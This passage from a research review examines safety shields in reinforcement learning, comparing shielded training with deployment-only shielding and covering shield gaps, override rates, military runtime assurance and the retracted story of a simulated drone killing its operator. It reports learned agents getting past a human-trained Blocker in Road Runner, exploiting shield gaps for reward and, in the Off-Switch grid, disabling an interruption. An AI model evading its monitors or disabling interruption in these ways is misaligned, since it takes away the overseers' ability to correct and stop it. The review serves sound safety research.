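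This proof does not cover opponents that break their own safety limits. The tournament included such opponents, since half of the comparison field played without shields. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent of each shield-trained policy had a win rate that was, on average, 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. These margins probably understate how exploitable the policies are, because the researchers drew opponents only from the tournament and did not train new ones to beat the finished policies.

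A real robot also played against a human, with ten trials per method in each role. As attacker, the shield-trained robot scored in seven trials and the early-termination robot in five. As defender, the shield-trained robot held out in seven and the early-termination robot in six. These small differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison robots all ran without a shield, so the trials don't compare shielding in training with shielding only at deployment. They do show why safety should be reported alongside performance. The CPO robot had a perfect safety record as defender because it wandered passively across the field, but it never stopped the human.

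### Comparisons with policies that never had a shield

Other studies leave out deployment-only shielding and compare a policy shielded in both training and deployment with one that was never shielded. They can show whether a shield hinders learning, the concern behind the perfect-shield theorem.

To test that theorem, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall. They trained SAC policies behind each of their two shields. One shield used a neural network to estimate safety, and the other simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could stop. For comparison, they trained CPO and ordinary SAC, ending each SAC episode at the first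 violation. They trained each method five times.

In the Goal task, the policies trained behind both shields and the ordinary SAC policies finished with nearly the same return, and CPO reached it only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the policies trained behind the simulating shield got clearly higher returns than all the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an exploring car into the wall, so a shield that prevents this leaves more useful experience to learn from. In the Goal task the direct path is often clear, so a shield has fewer wasted attempts to prevent.

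These results suggest that a shield need not lower performance, at least when the task can be done well within the limits. The comparison with SAC is fairer than the one with CPO, since all the SAC policies had the same network size and training budget. The researchers tuned one of their shields for high return and few violations but ran CPO exactly as released.

Drone research makes a similar claim. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, combined a shield during training with reward penalties and a method of resetting the drone safely. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, credit this combination with virtually eliminating safety violations, and Oh and colleagues cite the work as evidence that shields speed up learning. Penalties can teach a policy things that a shield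 alone does not, so gains from the combination don't show how much the shield contributed.

The same problem affects an ablation in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026). The policy chooses a control command and how long to hold it. Longer holds reduce sensing, computing and radio traffic, but an unstable machine can tip over during one. The shield uses a simplified model to predict the effect of each command. If the predicted tilt is too large, the shield substitutes a conventional controller's command and the shortest hold. Each override deducts 100 points from the policy's reward, and leaving the permitted region deducts 1,000. A step can earn at most 10 to 50 points, depending on the machine.

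The ablation disables both the override and its penalty. Haroon and colleagues report separate training runs for this condition, so the shield was absent during training. Their description of the resulting "no-RTA policy" implies that the shield was also absent during testing. They therefore compared a policy trained and tested with the shield to one trained and tested without it.

| Simulated machine | Average hold with shield and penalty | Average hold with neither |
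|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0.302 s | about 0.310 s |

On the first three machines, the policies with a shield held their commands for longer, and on the cart and the two-dimensional quadrotor they also kept closer to the target position. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the hold time barely changed, but its tilt roughly doubled without the shield. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield shapes what the policy learns and also protects the machine in use. Their experiments can't separate those two effects from each other or from the effect of the penalty. Testing a policy trained without the shield but used with it would have helped, as would testing one trained with the shield but without the penalty.

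### Training through an imperfect, learned shield

The perfect-shield theorem assumes a shield that is complete before training starts and never changes. In *FAITH*, the shield is a neural network that learns alongside the policy. A second network, the safety critic, predicts the worst harm that will follow an action. The shield's training then minimises

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ · [predicted harm + safety margin]₊

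where [ ]₊ means that the term counts only when it is positive. The first part keeps corrections small and the second discourages unsafe actions, with λ setting the balance. The researchers raise λ during training, so the shield becomes stricter. The policy trains with PPO on the task reward alone and meets the shield only through its effects on what happens.

One of the ablations comes close to a test of deployment-only shielding, because it removes the shield from the policy's training but keeps it in the finished system. Another trains a new policy behind a finished shield that no longer changes. Each condition had three training runs on a circling-car task from the same family as Oh and colleagues' and on a task in which a point moves along a line.

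| Condition | Car: return | Car: safe runs (%) | Point: return | Point: safe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and shield learn together | 19.20 | 100 | −220.64 | 100 |
| New policy trained behind the finished shield | 18.46 | 100 | −221.09 | 99.98 |
| Shield left out of the policy's training | 8.96 | 98.44 | −230.45 | 97.52 |

Leaving the shield out of the policy's training cut the car's return by more than half. It also made the car slightly less safe, even though the shield was there to keep it safe. The researchers suggest that a policy trained without the shield proposes more unsafe actions, which fill up the data the shield learns from and make the shield worse.

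The ablation therefore changed both the policy and the shield. The second row of the table removes part of the doubt, because it shows that a finished shield works well with a policy that had no part in its development, as long as the policy trains behind it. Adding the same finished shield to a policy trained without one would have settled the question. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the return of 8.96 comes from three training runs and has a standard deviation of 5.21.

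A further ablation shows how much the reward matters when a shield is weak. The moving point must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units away. When the researchers cut the maximum λ to a quarter, the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 0.01 percent and the return rose to about −208. The same change left the car safe in 95 percent of its runs. The point's runs were almost all unsafe because its reward gave it a constant incentive to leave the safe zone.

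*FAITH* also reports an experiment with a 29-joint humanoid robot, which had to walk at a commanded velocity while staying out of areas that represented people. For comparison, a policy trained without safety terms was given a conventional shield only at deployment. This shield corrected the robot's velocity commands using a model that treats the robot as a moving point. At one setting, the deployment-only system matched *FAITH* in safety, with 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs safe, but earned 8 percent less reward. At a looser setting, it matched *FAITH* in reward but had about 12 unsafe runs instead of 2. The two systems used different shields, so it is unknown how much of these gaps is due to training. Still, the result suggests that adding a shield after training need not ruin a policy that is already good at its task.

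### A shield fitted to a finished policy

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, the earlier example of deployment-only shielding, used PPO to train a throttle policy for a simulated F-16 and kept the safety requirement out of the reward. The researchers then recorded flights by the finished policy, fitted a simple formula that predicts the next airspeed, and measured its prediction errors. *Conformal prediction* turns these errors into a margin of error, and the researchers chose a margin meant to cover 70 percent of them. During deployment, the shield picks a throttle setting that should keep the airspeed within its required band even at the unfavourable end of the margin.

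Under normal conditions, the policy met the requirement in all 20 test flights with or without a shield. The hardest scenario had different aerodynamics, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The aircraft had to stay within 2 percent of that speed for the last five seconds. It did so in 12 of 20 flights with the policy alone, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal shield. However, with the conformal shield, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3 to settle after a change in the commanded speed under normal conditions.

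Adding a shield at deployment improved performance in the F-16 experiment but often reduced it in the touchdown game, probably because the F-16 shield enforced the task itself. The F-16 policy had been trained to hold the commanded airspeed, and the shield's corrections helped it do so. In the touchdown game, winning meant moving close to the limits, and the corrections interfered with that. The F-16 shield had also been fitted to recordings of this particular policy, so it suited the policy's behavior even though the policy had trained without it.

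The study did not include a policy trained with the shield, so it can't show whether shielding in training is better than shielding only at deployment. Its task is also very narrow, with two changing quantities and one control. The margin came from recordings of normal flights, and a conformal guarantee weakens when conditions in use differ from those in the recordings, as they did in the hardest scenario.

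### A better pair or a safer policy

Sorting the experiments by what the researchers ran shows which claim each one can support.

| Experiment | Never shielded | Shield added for use | Shield kept throughout | Shield removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car in Safety Gymnasium | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *FAITH* | Yes | Yes, but the shield differed too | Yes | No |
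| Control with variable hold times | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| F-16 airspeed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The claim about the pair rests on comparing the third and fourth columns. Two of the experiments allow this comparison, and both favour shielded training. The touchdown game is the stronger evidence because its shield was the same in both regimes.

The claim about the policy alone requires results in the last column, which is empty. The good results in the fourth column can't substitute for them. In the moving-point task, the finished *FAITH* system heads for the edge of the safe zone and brakes just in time. Either the policy or the shield could be doing the braking, and the published trajectories would look the same in both cases. If the shield does it, the policy would drive straight out of the zone without the shield, and nothing in its reward would have taught it not to.

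In the touchdown game, the shield-trained policies may play safely even without the shield, because interventions made them lose games during training. But the shield looked for the smallest acceptable correction, training did not penalize the policies for being overridden, and Hamilton and colleagues' docking policies broke their speed limit heavily after similar training. For the policies trained by early termination, falls and collisions had ended episodes throughout training, and these policies kept 84 percent of their symmetric games safe without a shield. They might be safer than the shield-trained policies when neither has a shield. Another round of simulated games with the existing policies could test this without new training.

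Oh and colleagues' data hint at the same contrast. Their ordinary SAC policies caused many violations early on, but the total levelled off as training continued, which shows that the policies had learned to avoid violations. Behind the simulating shield, the total stayed at zero throughout. That is a much better record for the car, but the shield would have kept the total at zero whatever the policies had learned.

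### What a falling override rate can show

Researchers who do not test a policy with the shield switched off often point instead to overrides that become rarer or smaller during training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated car to drift along a curved path. Their policy proposes how sharply the car should turn, and the shield adjusts this to keep the car's predicted position within 1.5 metres of the path. They show three episodes from different stages of training. In the first, the shield makes large corrections, but the car still strays so far that the episode ends early. The corrections are smaller in the second, and in the third the policy's proposals are smooth and need little correction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, after enough training, the shield could be left out to save computing time, but they did not test the policy without it.

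Three selected episodes are weak evidence of a trend, and the reward and the training noise could also explain one. The reward penalised the car for straying from its line and deducted more beyond 1.5 metres, the limit that the shield enforced, so the policy could have learned to stay close from the reward alone. The training method also added random noise to the policy's proposals and reduced it over time. If the published decay rate applied to every step of 3,000 full-length episodes, the noise would have shrunk by more than 90 percent, and the corrections it caused would have shrunk too.

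The rate can also fall for either of the two reasons described earlier, because it is a product:

override rate = share of steps near the limit × share of proposals there that the shield rejects

Suppose a policy starts out near the limit on 40 percent of steps and the shield rejects half of its proposals there, and therefore overrides 20 percent of all steps. This override rate falls to 2 percent if the policy comes near the limit on only 4 percent of steps and proposes the same actions there as before. It also falls to 2 percent if the policy comes near the limit as often as before but the shield rejects only 5 percent of its proposals there. The first policy has learned to stay away from the limit, but half of its proposals would still be unsafe if a gust of wind or an opponent forced it there. The second has learned what to do at the limit but spends much of its time there, where a small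 error matters. When the shield is also learning, as in *FAITH*, the override rate can change even if the policy does not.

An override rate of zero is more informative than a falling one, because it means the policy chose every executed action. Haroon and colleagues report that their SAC policies triggered no overrides in tests on the first three machines. Their chosen policy for the three-dimensional quadrotor also triggered none, even when they changed the aircraft's mass by 30 percent in either direction or disturbed its thrust. In those tests, the aircraft would have flown the same way with the shield switched off. This is the best evidence in these studies that a shield-trained policy can be safe without the shield.

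It does not show that the shield itself taught the policy, because training also included the large override penalty. A version with only an adaptive penalty and no shield did equally well on the three-dimensional quadrotor, with equally long holds and no violations. The penalty did not work with every algorithm. On the pendulum, PPO policies either learned very short holds or kept triggering the shield. The thrust disturbances were also a mild test, because they mainly affected the aircraft's height, while the shield monitored its tilt.

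A low override rate may also hold only under the test conditions. Haroon and colleagues used a relative of Q-learning to train another policy to balance a pole on a cart. At the best setting, the shield overrode the policy on 0.04 percent of steps. When they reduced the simulated mass by 30 percent without retraining the policy, the shield kept every run safe but had to override the policy on 13.9 percent of steps.

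## Evidence on shields with gaps

An override count includes only the unsafe actions that a shield catches. To find out whether a policy uses a shield's gaps, experimenters must count the violations that get past the shield and track them through training. In the few studies that do this, shielded policies mostly committed far fewer violations than unshielded ones. Where violations stayed common, breaking the rule usually earned the policy more reward.

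### Where gaps come from

A shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model of the world. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. Designers also limit the model to the features that matter for safety, because the computation otherwise grows too large. If they wrongly leave out a feature, the shield cannot account for it.

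Only some modelling errors open a gap in a shield. Carr and colleagues prove that, for shields that must rule out disaster completely, the model needs to list every possible transition but not their probabilities. Including transitions that never happen doesn't make the shield less safe, but omitting a real one, such as a gust pushing a drone two cells instead of one, generally destroys the safety guarantee.

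Probabilistic shields need accurate probabilities as well. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, work out how accurate these must be for a shield that learns its model from experience. If ε is the risk permitted at a step and H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, the error in the predicted outcome of each action may be at most

ε / H

With a permitted risk ε of 1 percent and H = 100 steps, the limit is 0.0001. To reach it, the learner has to try every action, including the dangerous ones, in every state. The number of trials grows with the square of H/ε, so halving the permitted risk quadruples it. In the paper's experiments, policies fell short of the promised safety mainly in tasks with many states.

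A shield may also have a correct model but lack information about the current state. Some rules depend on past events, which an observation of the present does not show. Goodall and Belardinelli use the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. They write this rule as an automaton with 31 states, which in effect counts the steps. A shield that did not track the steps could not enforce the rule.

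The rule a shield enforces can itself omit a case. The usual probabilistic limit ignores risks already taken, so a policy can take the same 10 percent risk at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli set a total risk limit for the whole episode and divide it among the steps. Splitting a total of 10 percent equally over four steps allows 2.5 percent at each step, so the shield would not allow the 10 percent action even once. Because equal shares are so cautious, Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running balance that deducts only the immediate risk of each action.

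Learned shields add their own errors. The safety guarantee of the shield in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a critic that estimates risk. The guarantee in *FAITH* covers an ideal filter, not the learned one the robot uses.

### Looking too few steps ahead

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest measurements of a gap caused by a short horizon. Its probabilistic shield estimates the environment's probabilities from experience and normally allows a 5 percent risk of a violation within its horizon. The researchers trained 100 Q-learning policies at each horizon they tested.

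In one task, the policy chooses between two roads at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57 | 40.1 |
| Looks 6 to 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1 |
| Looks 100 to 200 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0 |

If the risk were the same at every step, the cumulative risk would exceed 5 percent after about 10 steps, and a shield looking 12 steps ahead would have blocked the road. Most of the danger must therefore lie near the end of the road. A shield that looks 75 steps ahead detects no problem at the junction, and by the time the danger is within range, the policy has no other road to take.

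Training penalised violations, but the more frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. The policies trained behind the short-sighted shields therefore ended up on the same road as the unshielded ones. The reward already favoured that road and the shields failed to close it, so the shields did not draw the policies to the gap.

In a second task, a spacecraft-like agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and the gap narrows gradually as the horizon lengthens. With a 6-step horizon, 47.1 percent of episodes were unsafe and the average reward was 24.61. At 100 steps, the figures were 4.0 percent and 8.27, and at 200 steps they were 1.5 percent and 1.24. A wider gap brought more reward and more violations, as theory predicts for the best policy behind an imperfect shield.

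Goodall and Belardinelli's proofs assume a horizon long enough to reveal any excessive risk. This assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, since it will crash soon. The two-road task shows what happens when designers choose too short a horizon.

### Two ways of checking the same kind of fallback

A shield with a short horizon can still be free of gaps. In the car experiments by Oh and colleagues, both shields relied on a learned fallback controller that had no guarantee of its own. The value-based shield checked each action using a neural network's estimate of safety, while the rollout-based shield allowed an action only if the car then stopped within 100 steps in simulation.

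The rollout-based shield allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. The value-based shield allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method, CPO or ordinary SAC. Oh and colleagues attribute its violations to errors in the network's approximation. CPO caused the most violations in the Goal task, and SAC caused the most in the Circle task.

Shortening the horizon would make the rollout-based shield more cautious, because it blocks any action it cannot prove safe within the horizon, but it makes the shield in the two-road task more permissive, because that shield blocks an action only if it finds danger within the horizon. The rollout method also depends on accurate predictions of the car's movements. These are easy to get when the car is simulated, but on a real vehicle they would come from another imperfect model.

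If the policies had learned to exploit the value-based shield's errors, violations should have become more frequent during training. Oh and colleagues observe that the cumulative violation totals flatten, but they interpret this only for ordinary SAC. A flat curve behind the value-based shield would also be weak evidence that policies do not exploit gaps. Each violation ended the episode and the policy lost all its later reward, so gaps were hardly ever worth exploiting. The researchers had also tried several thresholds for this shield and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations, so an untuned shield might have allowed more violations.

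### A learned blocker in three games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a learned shield in Atari games, including one where violations could earn reward. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a defined catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for proposing such an action. They then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions and supervise the rest of training. They set its threshold to minimise missed catastrophes, so it also blocked some harmless actions.

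The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

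The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not supervised before. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and a different learning algorithm, and by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The last agent tested the Blocker harder than an ordinary one would, but the forbidden zone in Pong is easy to recognise.

Road Runner has more varied catastrophes, and some deaths raised the agent's score. After about 16 million frames, the agent learned to get past an early version of the Blocker to score higher, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to a final rate of 0.0001.

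Such a Blocker needs many examples of attempted catastrophes, which become scarce as the agent improves. Early in the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, compared with about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the zone. At 0.8 seconds of human attention per observation, collecting the same 120 examples from the improved agent would have taken about 110 days. A learned shield may therefore have to get most of its examples from early training, when the policy behaves differently than it does later.

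The improved agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes in Pong. The attempts disappeared when the researchers stopped its learning and made it always choose its preferred action. They conclude that the agent periodically forgot what it had learned. A shield's errors can therefore matter throughout training, even after the policy appears to have learned the rule.

### When the policy influences the shield

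The policy's behaviour can create gaps in a shield that learns alongside it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this in a task where an aircraft must keep its distance from another. The adaptive shield uses the worst-case probabilities consistent with its data. It rates rarely visited states as more dangerous than familiar ones because their range of possible probabilities is wider. The policy visits high-reward states more often, so the shield comes to rate them as safer than the alternatives. The resulting policies received slightly more reward than those behind a shield that used the true probabilities, and took slightly more risk to do so.

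The shield may then keep the policy on a mediocre route because the shield has too little data to identify a safer one. Updating the shield more often made the aircraft policies less safe, which fits this explanation. With updates every 250 episodes, 12.9 percent of the final policies' episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 percent with updates every 2,000. But more frequent updates made the policies safer in the gravity task, so the pattern does not hold across tasks.

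During training, the researchers deliberately made five percent of actions random and let them bypass the shield, so that the learner could discover whether blocked actions were really dangerous. Without this exploration, policies in two of the tasks missed better routes. Because of the bypass, the total number of violations during training includes both unsafe actions that the shield missed and ones it never checked. The percentages for final policies are a better measure of the shield's gaps.

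Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if an immature shield lets a profitable unsafe action through, the policy may keep proposing that action even after the shield has closed the gap. In the speed-cap example, suppose the cap starts working only after the policy has earned 9 per step at speed 9. If the algorithm stores only executed actions, nothing lowers the old value estimate for proposing 9. Goodall and Belardinelli's remedy assigns a value of zero to any action that the current shield rejects. Their method assumes that rewards are never negative, so no permitted action can have a lower value. The remedy does not affect gaps that are still open.

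### Three readings of a violation

A violation behind a shield can result from *chance error*. If the shield mistakenly allows a fixed share of unsafe actions, fewer should get through as the policy learns to propose fewer. The early spikes in Road Runner deaths fit this explanation because they coincided with lower scores, so the agent gained nothing from them. Some shields permit a little risk by design, so a violation is not always an error. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Those trained behind shields with risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent committed a small number of violations, while unshielded agents kept committing them throughout training.

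Another possibility is *drift*, in which training takes the policy into states on which nobody trained or tested the shield. Violations then rise whether or not the policy is rewarded for them. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. The training method in *FAITH* keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe actions so that the learned shield stays accurate on them as the policy changes. These examples cannot prepare the shield for states the policy has never visited.

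The third reading is *selection*, in which the learning algorithm reinforces violations because they increase reward. Violations should then rise together with reward, as they did late in the Road Runner experiment. Drift and selection can also combine, as when a policy reaches an uncovered state by accident, receives more reward there, and returns because of it.

Each explanation implies a different repair. Chance errors require a more accurate shield, and drift requires new data from the states that the policy now visits. If training selects for violations, closing one gap may not be enough, because continued training can find another that increases reward. Changing the reward so that violations no longer increase it would address the cause.

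### A test that would separate them

A count of violations cannot distinguish these readings unless experimenters also know how many unsafe actions the policy proposed. An independent monitor in the simulator could supply both figures:

miss rate = unsafe actions let through / all unsafe actions proposed

Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 unsafe actions early in training and the shield lets 10 through. Later the policy proposes only 100, and the shield again lets 10 through. The number of violations is the same, but the miss rate has risen from 1 to 10 percent. Random errors at a constant rate cannot easily explain that rise, so the remaining explanations are drift and selection.

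To separate those two, experimenters could build a shield with two gaps that are the same size and equally easy to reach. The forbidden action would earn extra reward in one gap and nothing in the other. The shield's training data should cover neither gap.

| Reading | Use of the two gaps | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | About equal | Falls as the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions |
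| Drift | About equal | Rises as the policy reaches new states |
| Selection | Mostly the gap that pays | Rises together with reward |

The experiment should also include policies trained without a shield and policies trained behind a version of the shield without gaps. Researchers would freeze all the policies and run them behind the shield with gaps. If the policies trained behind that shield used the rewarded gap more than those trained behind the gapless version, the gap would have changed what they learned. If they also used it more than the policies trained without a shield, training behind the shield would have increased their use of the gap.

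None of these studies ran the full test. The two-road results meet the first condition but not the second, since unshielded policies took the dangerous road just as often. That task could not have shown a shield pushing policies towards the gap, because it had only one forbidden road. A suitable task needs at least two violations that increase reward, with the shield blocking the one that increases it more. In the earlier three-route example, which has this structure, the shield diverts a reward-maximising policy from the direct route to the uncovered one.

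## Military evidence, and how a weapon's abort differs from a flight-safety shield

A limited search found no public report on what a military policy learned from training behind a shield, although learned policies have flown fighter aircraft and shields have saved pilots' lives. The published material is mainly a hazard analysis, accounts of flight tests and a Pentagon directive. The shields it describes prevent collisions and keep aircraft within set limits. A weapon's abort has a different purpose and often a different trigger, so a policy may respond to it differently.

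### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

The most detailed document is *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It develops safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained with PPO would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and would carry a safety pilot who could take over at any time.

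Their method looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts of a system, as well as by broken parts. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be unsafe if it came in the wrong situation, failed to come, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or too short a time. Each unsafe case leads to a scenario and a safety requirement.

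Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards. The aircraft might come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre violently enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. It might also fail to store its test data or fail to carry out the planned operation. An unnecessary intervention counts as a hazard under the last of these because it ends the test early.

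The wingman would have three layers of protection. A filter would make the smallest correction that prevents a collision or a boundary violation, as an ASIF does. An envelope protection monitor would hand control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed or angle of attack. The pilot could also take over without waiting for the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a training episode whenever the policy breaks one of the monitor's limits. The policy would then lose all later reward from that episode, whereas a small correction by the filter would barely reduce its reward. By the earlier argument about gentle corrections and those that sharply reduce reward, the policy should learn to stay well within the monitor's limits but might still rely on the filter. The analysis does not test this prediction.

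A network whose training ignored the safety limits may propose unsafe commands, so their main training requirement is to use penalties, a shield, or both during training. The docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these options are not interchangeable, because penalties sometimes prevented speeding after the shield was turned off and shielding alone did not.

Penalties must also cover limits that the filter does not enforce. For example, the wingman should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead aircraft has flown in the past minute, because jet wash there could make the wingman lose control. A brief crossing may be harmless, so Hobbs and colleagues treat this distance as a soft constraint for the network to learn and the safety pilot to watch. The filter has no information about jet wash and could steer the wingman into it while preventing a collision.

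The analysis also considers failures of the shield itself:

| Failure | Possible cause | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| The shield sends an unsafe command | A faulty position report, mismatched units or flight conditions outside its design range | Check inputs and outputs, duplicate the computation and design for the full flight envelope |
| The shield acts too late | Unsynchronised clocks or a calculation that overruns its time slot | Use a common clock and leave spare computing time |
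| The shield sends no command | Lost data, or no safe command can be found | Alert the safety pilot |
| The crew switches the shield back on after a limit has already been broken | The aircraft crossed the limit while the shield was off | Check the limits and warn the crew first |

Several responses depend on the safety pilot, and an uncrewed weapon would not have one. Hobbs and colleagues also assume daylight, good weather and no adversary. They write that no system is perfect and that designers should set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms.

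Two of the five objectives for Have Leash concern the training method. The team planned to evaluate one network trained with run time assurance and another trained without it. If both flew with the shield on, the test would compare shielded training with deployment-only shielding on a real aircraft. The analysis was written before the flights and contains no results.

In an earlier flight test, Have Raider, the collision avoidance system recorded when it would have intervened but did not take control, and a safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Engineers could study a learned policy's own proposals by running a shield the same way, letting the proposals take effect while counting those the shield would have blocked. Have Raider used a conventional controller, so it gives no evidence about learning.

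### The X-62A dogfights

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the company's work on policies that flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The policies learned through reinforcement learning in simulation, flying millions of dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then tested them in detailed simulations and with real aircraft hardware before supervised flights.

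In military flying, a "knock-it-off" call stops a practice engagement. The criteria for these flights included staying above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. The call is the closest thing to a weapon's abort in these flight tests, although these two criteria are simple physical distances. Shield AI does not disclose whether crossing these limits ended a simulated dogfight during training, or whether a shield filtered the policies' actions during training. The company calls near-zero safety violations a top priority but gives no count of violations or interventions.

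One safety problem did lead to a change in training. Test pilots found that the AI approached its opponent too aggressively and recommended limiting its closing speed based on distance. Engineers added this constraint to training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. It does not specify whether they used a penalty, a shield or some other method, so the example is not evidence for any particular one.

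The X-62A has a shield in flight. According to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), the aircraft's envelope monitor confines experimental software to a reduced part of the flight range and gives control to a human if the aircraft leaves that part. A successful flight is therefore evidence about the policy, the monitor and the safety pilot together. To assess the policy alone, outside readers would need to know when the monitor or pilot intervened and what the policy proposed at those moments.

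### Ground collision avoidance and Shield AI's runtime assurance flights

The shield with the best safety record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on crewed jets. It takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it to safety and returns control to the pilot. Castrejon reported in June 2023 that it had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft. This is strong evidence that a switching shield can work in service, but the jets are flown by human pilots, so the record can't show how training with a shield affects a learned policy. Pilots may also adapt to a safety system, and a count of rescues is not enough to tell whether any of them fly lower because they trust it.

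Testers also have to check that Auto GCAS doesn't intervene unnecessarily. In 2019, an F-35 flew at low level through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false collision warnings at realistic operating heights.

Mark Mote, who co-wrote a tutorial on runtime assurance with Hobbs, told Castrejon that engineers can guarantee the safety of a potentially unsafe system without knowing anything about the algorithm inside. This would be true of a perfect shield, but when the shield is imperfect, safety also depends on the policy. In the asymmetric touchdown game, violations were at least about twice as common when the learned shield supervised policies trained without it as when it supervised policies trained with it.

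*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three flight tests of the runtime assurance layer that Shield AI is developing for its Hivemind autonomy software. In June 2025, a Cessna 170 carried the ground collision avoidance system, which issued "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind directed a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the system intervened to prevent an impact. In November, the company used a Bearhawk 5 to test ground avoidance combined with a system that keeps aircraft apart. These tests covered four kinds of air encounter and a case in which the aircraft had to avoid both traffic and terrain.

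Logan does not say whether any Hivemind policy trained behind this layer, or whether the software in these flights used reinforcement learning. He reports no failure rates or number of repetitions. The flights are evidence that the company has demonstrated the layer in particular scenarios, but not that the layer would catch every unsafe proposal. A short Royal Australian Air Force item describes SAMURAI, a US–Japanese project on runtime assurance for drones, but reports no test results.

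| Programme | Who or what controlled the aircraft | Was the shield present in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Have Leash | A neural network, in a proposed test | Planned for one network and not for another |
| X-62A dogfights | Policies trained by reinforcement learning | Undisclosed |
| Auto GCAS | Human pilots | Not applicable |
| Shield AI's 2025 flights | Hivemind in the August test; not specified for the others | Undisclosed |

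### The story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force (not the Hamilton of the docking study) told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, an operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. After it lost points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

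The story spread widely as a report of an experiment. Colonel Hamilton then said he had misspoken and the Air Force had never run the simulation. He described the story as a thought experiment, so it provides no data about military control policies.

The mechanism he described matches a reward-maximising learner's incentive to remove an obstacle to reward. For training to produce this behaviour, though, the simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy. The policy would also have to try destroying them, and its algorithm would have to respond to lost permissions. The closest experimental result in this literature comes from the small Off-Switch grid, where two algorithms learned to disable an interruption and two did not.

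### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy on such weapons. Its guidelines are meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

Under the Pentagon guidance quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon should complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. An automatic shield could include a time or area limit, but a request for operator input brings a person into the decision.

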